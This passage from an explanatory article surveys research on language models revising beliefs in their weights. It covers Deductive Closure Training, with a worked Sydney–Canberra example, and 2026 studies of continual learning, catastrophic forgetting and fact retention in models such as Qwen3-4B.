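Next they introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When the networks kept training on their own texts, they came to accept the new sentence and adjusted related beliefs without becoming much less coherent, though the changes followed Bayes' rule only roughly. When they trained on the new sentence alone, they accepted it but their other beliefs became badly inconsistent. Mixing the sentence with a record of their earlier beliefs was even worse and left them with almost no definite beliefs. The networks apparently had to keep working out new consequences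 as they learned.

This is the clearest case here of a network revising its weights in response to contrary evidence, but the language had only one kind of fact. Even in that simple language, the same network could respond very differently to similar pieces of evidence, and Betz and Richardson could not explain why.

Akyürek and colleagues applied a related idea to English. Their method, Deductive Closure Training, has three steps:

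1. The model starts with a claim and writes statements that the claim implies and others that contradict it.
2. It estimates the probability that each statement is true. Software then finds the most probable set of truth values that breaks none of the implications or contradictions.
3. The model trains on the statements marked as true.

The second step works like the outside constraint solvers described earlier, but here the result changes the weights. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It assigns 0.3 to an implication, that parliament meets in Sydney, and 0.8 to a contradicting statement, that Canberra is the capital. Accepting the original claim means accepting the implication and rejecting the statement about Canberra, which scores 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042. Rejecting the claim allows the model to reject the implication and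 accept the statement about Canberra, which scores 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168. Because the second score is higher, the model trains on the statement about Canberra and corrects its mistake.

Now suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to parliament being in Sydney and 0.6 to Canberra being the capital. Accepting the claim scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.196, and rejecting it scores 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126. The model had given both Sydney and Canberra a better than even chance of being the capital. Training removes this contradiction by raising the probability of two false statements and lowering that of the true one. This makes the model more consistent but also more confident in its error, which a later check for contradictions is then less likely to find.

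The gains outweighed such losses on the tests that Akyürek and colleagues ran. Llama 2 7B's accuracy at judging claims rose from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent without outside information, but only to 77.5 per cent when the consistency check was left out. The model was also tested on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The share of pairs in which it called both claims true fell from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. But the published figures imply that the share in which it called both false rose from 18.4 to 27.6 per cent, so part of the change came from a greater tendency to call claims false.

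The method also helped with new facts from a trusted source, where the starting claim is fixed as true. The share of correct answers about consequences rose to 30.0 per cent after 10 edits and to 15.4 per cent after 1,000. On the reversal curse, the model's success at naming a celebrity's child when given the parent rose from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues followed only one layer of implications, and they warn that the training may perpetuate false statements that their tests didn't catch. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and stronger models might start with fewer errors for the training to reinforce.

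### Continual learning in 2026

A deployed model would need to absorb many corrections one after another, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) attributes this to networks storing everything in the same set of weights, so training to improve a model's mathematics can make its writing or programming worse.

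In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B by writing 20 invented facts into its weights, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. The correct answer is no, because the cold would melt the vessel.

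When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, it answered only 1 per cent of the questions about the first 19 facts by the end. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent. A further test with ten later facts showed that retention depended on how those later facts were taught. The model still answered 44 to 48 per cent of the questions about the original fact if the later training was varied, but only 8 to 9 per cent if it was repetitive. The training used for the original fact made no clear difference.

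Forgetting was also incomplete. After repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained from training. So a fact can stop affecting a model's answers without disappearing from its weights, and the same may be true of a false belief that later training has corrected.

Continual learning already works better for narrow tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from Bosch on 25 product configurations that entered production at different times. Methods designed to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. A maintenance model predicts far fewer kinds of thing than a language model, and its predictions can be checked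 against later repair records.

Google has proposed Nested Learning, a language-model design in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. A prototype did better than a standard transformer on several benchmarks, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, judged in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the design doesn't solve forgetting.

Developers also have practical reasons to leave a deployed model's weights unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating them is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time, because safety reviews and test reports apply to one exact set of weights. Goodhart adds that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. *Learning on the Job* (2026) avoids the problem by having agents learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen.

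None of these 2026 papers tests a widely used chat model that updates its weights from its conversations. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. To make that prediction falsifiable, he would have to say how much a model may forget under a satisfying solution. O'Neill and colleagues' test could set that limit, for instance by requiring a model to answer nearly as well after 20 new facts as it does with the relevant fact in its context. With the fact in its context, the original Qwen model scored 91 per cent under more lenient marking.
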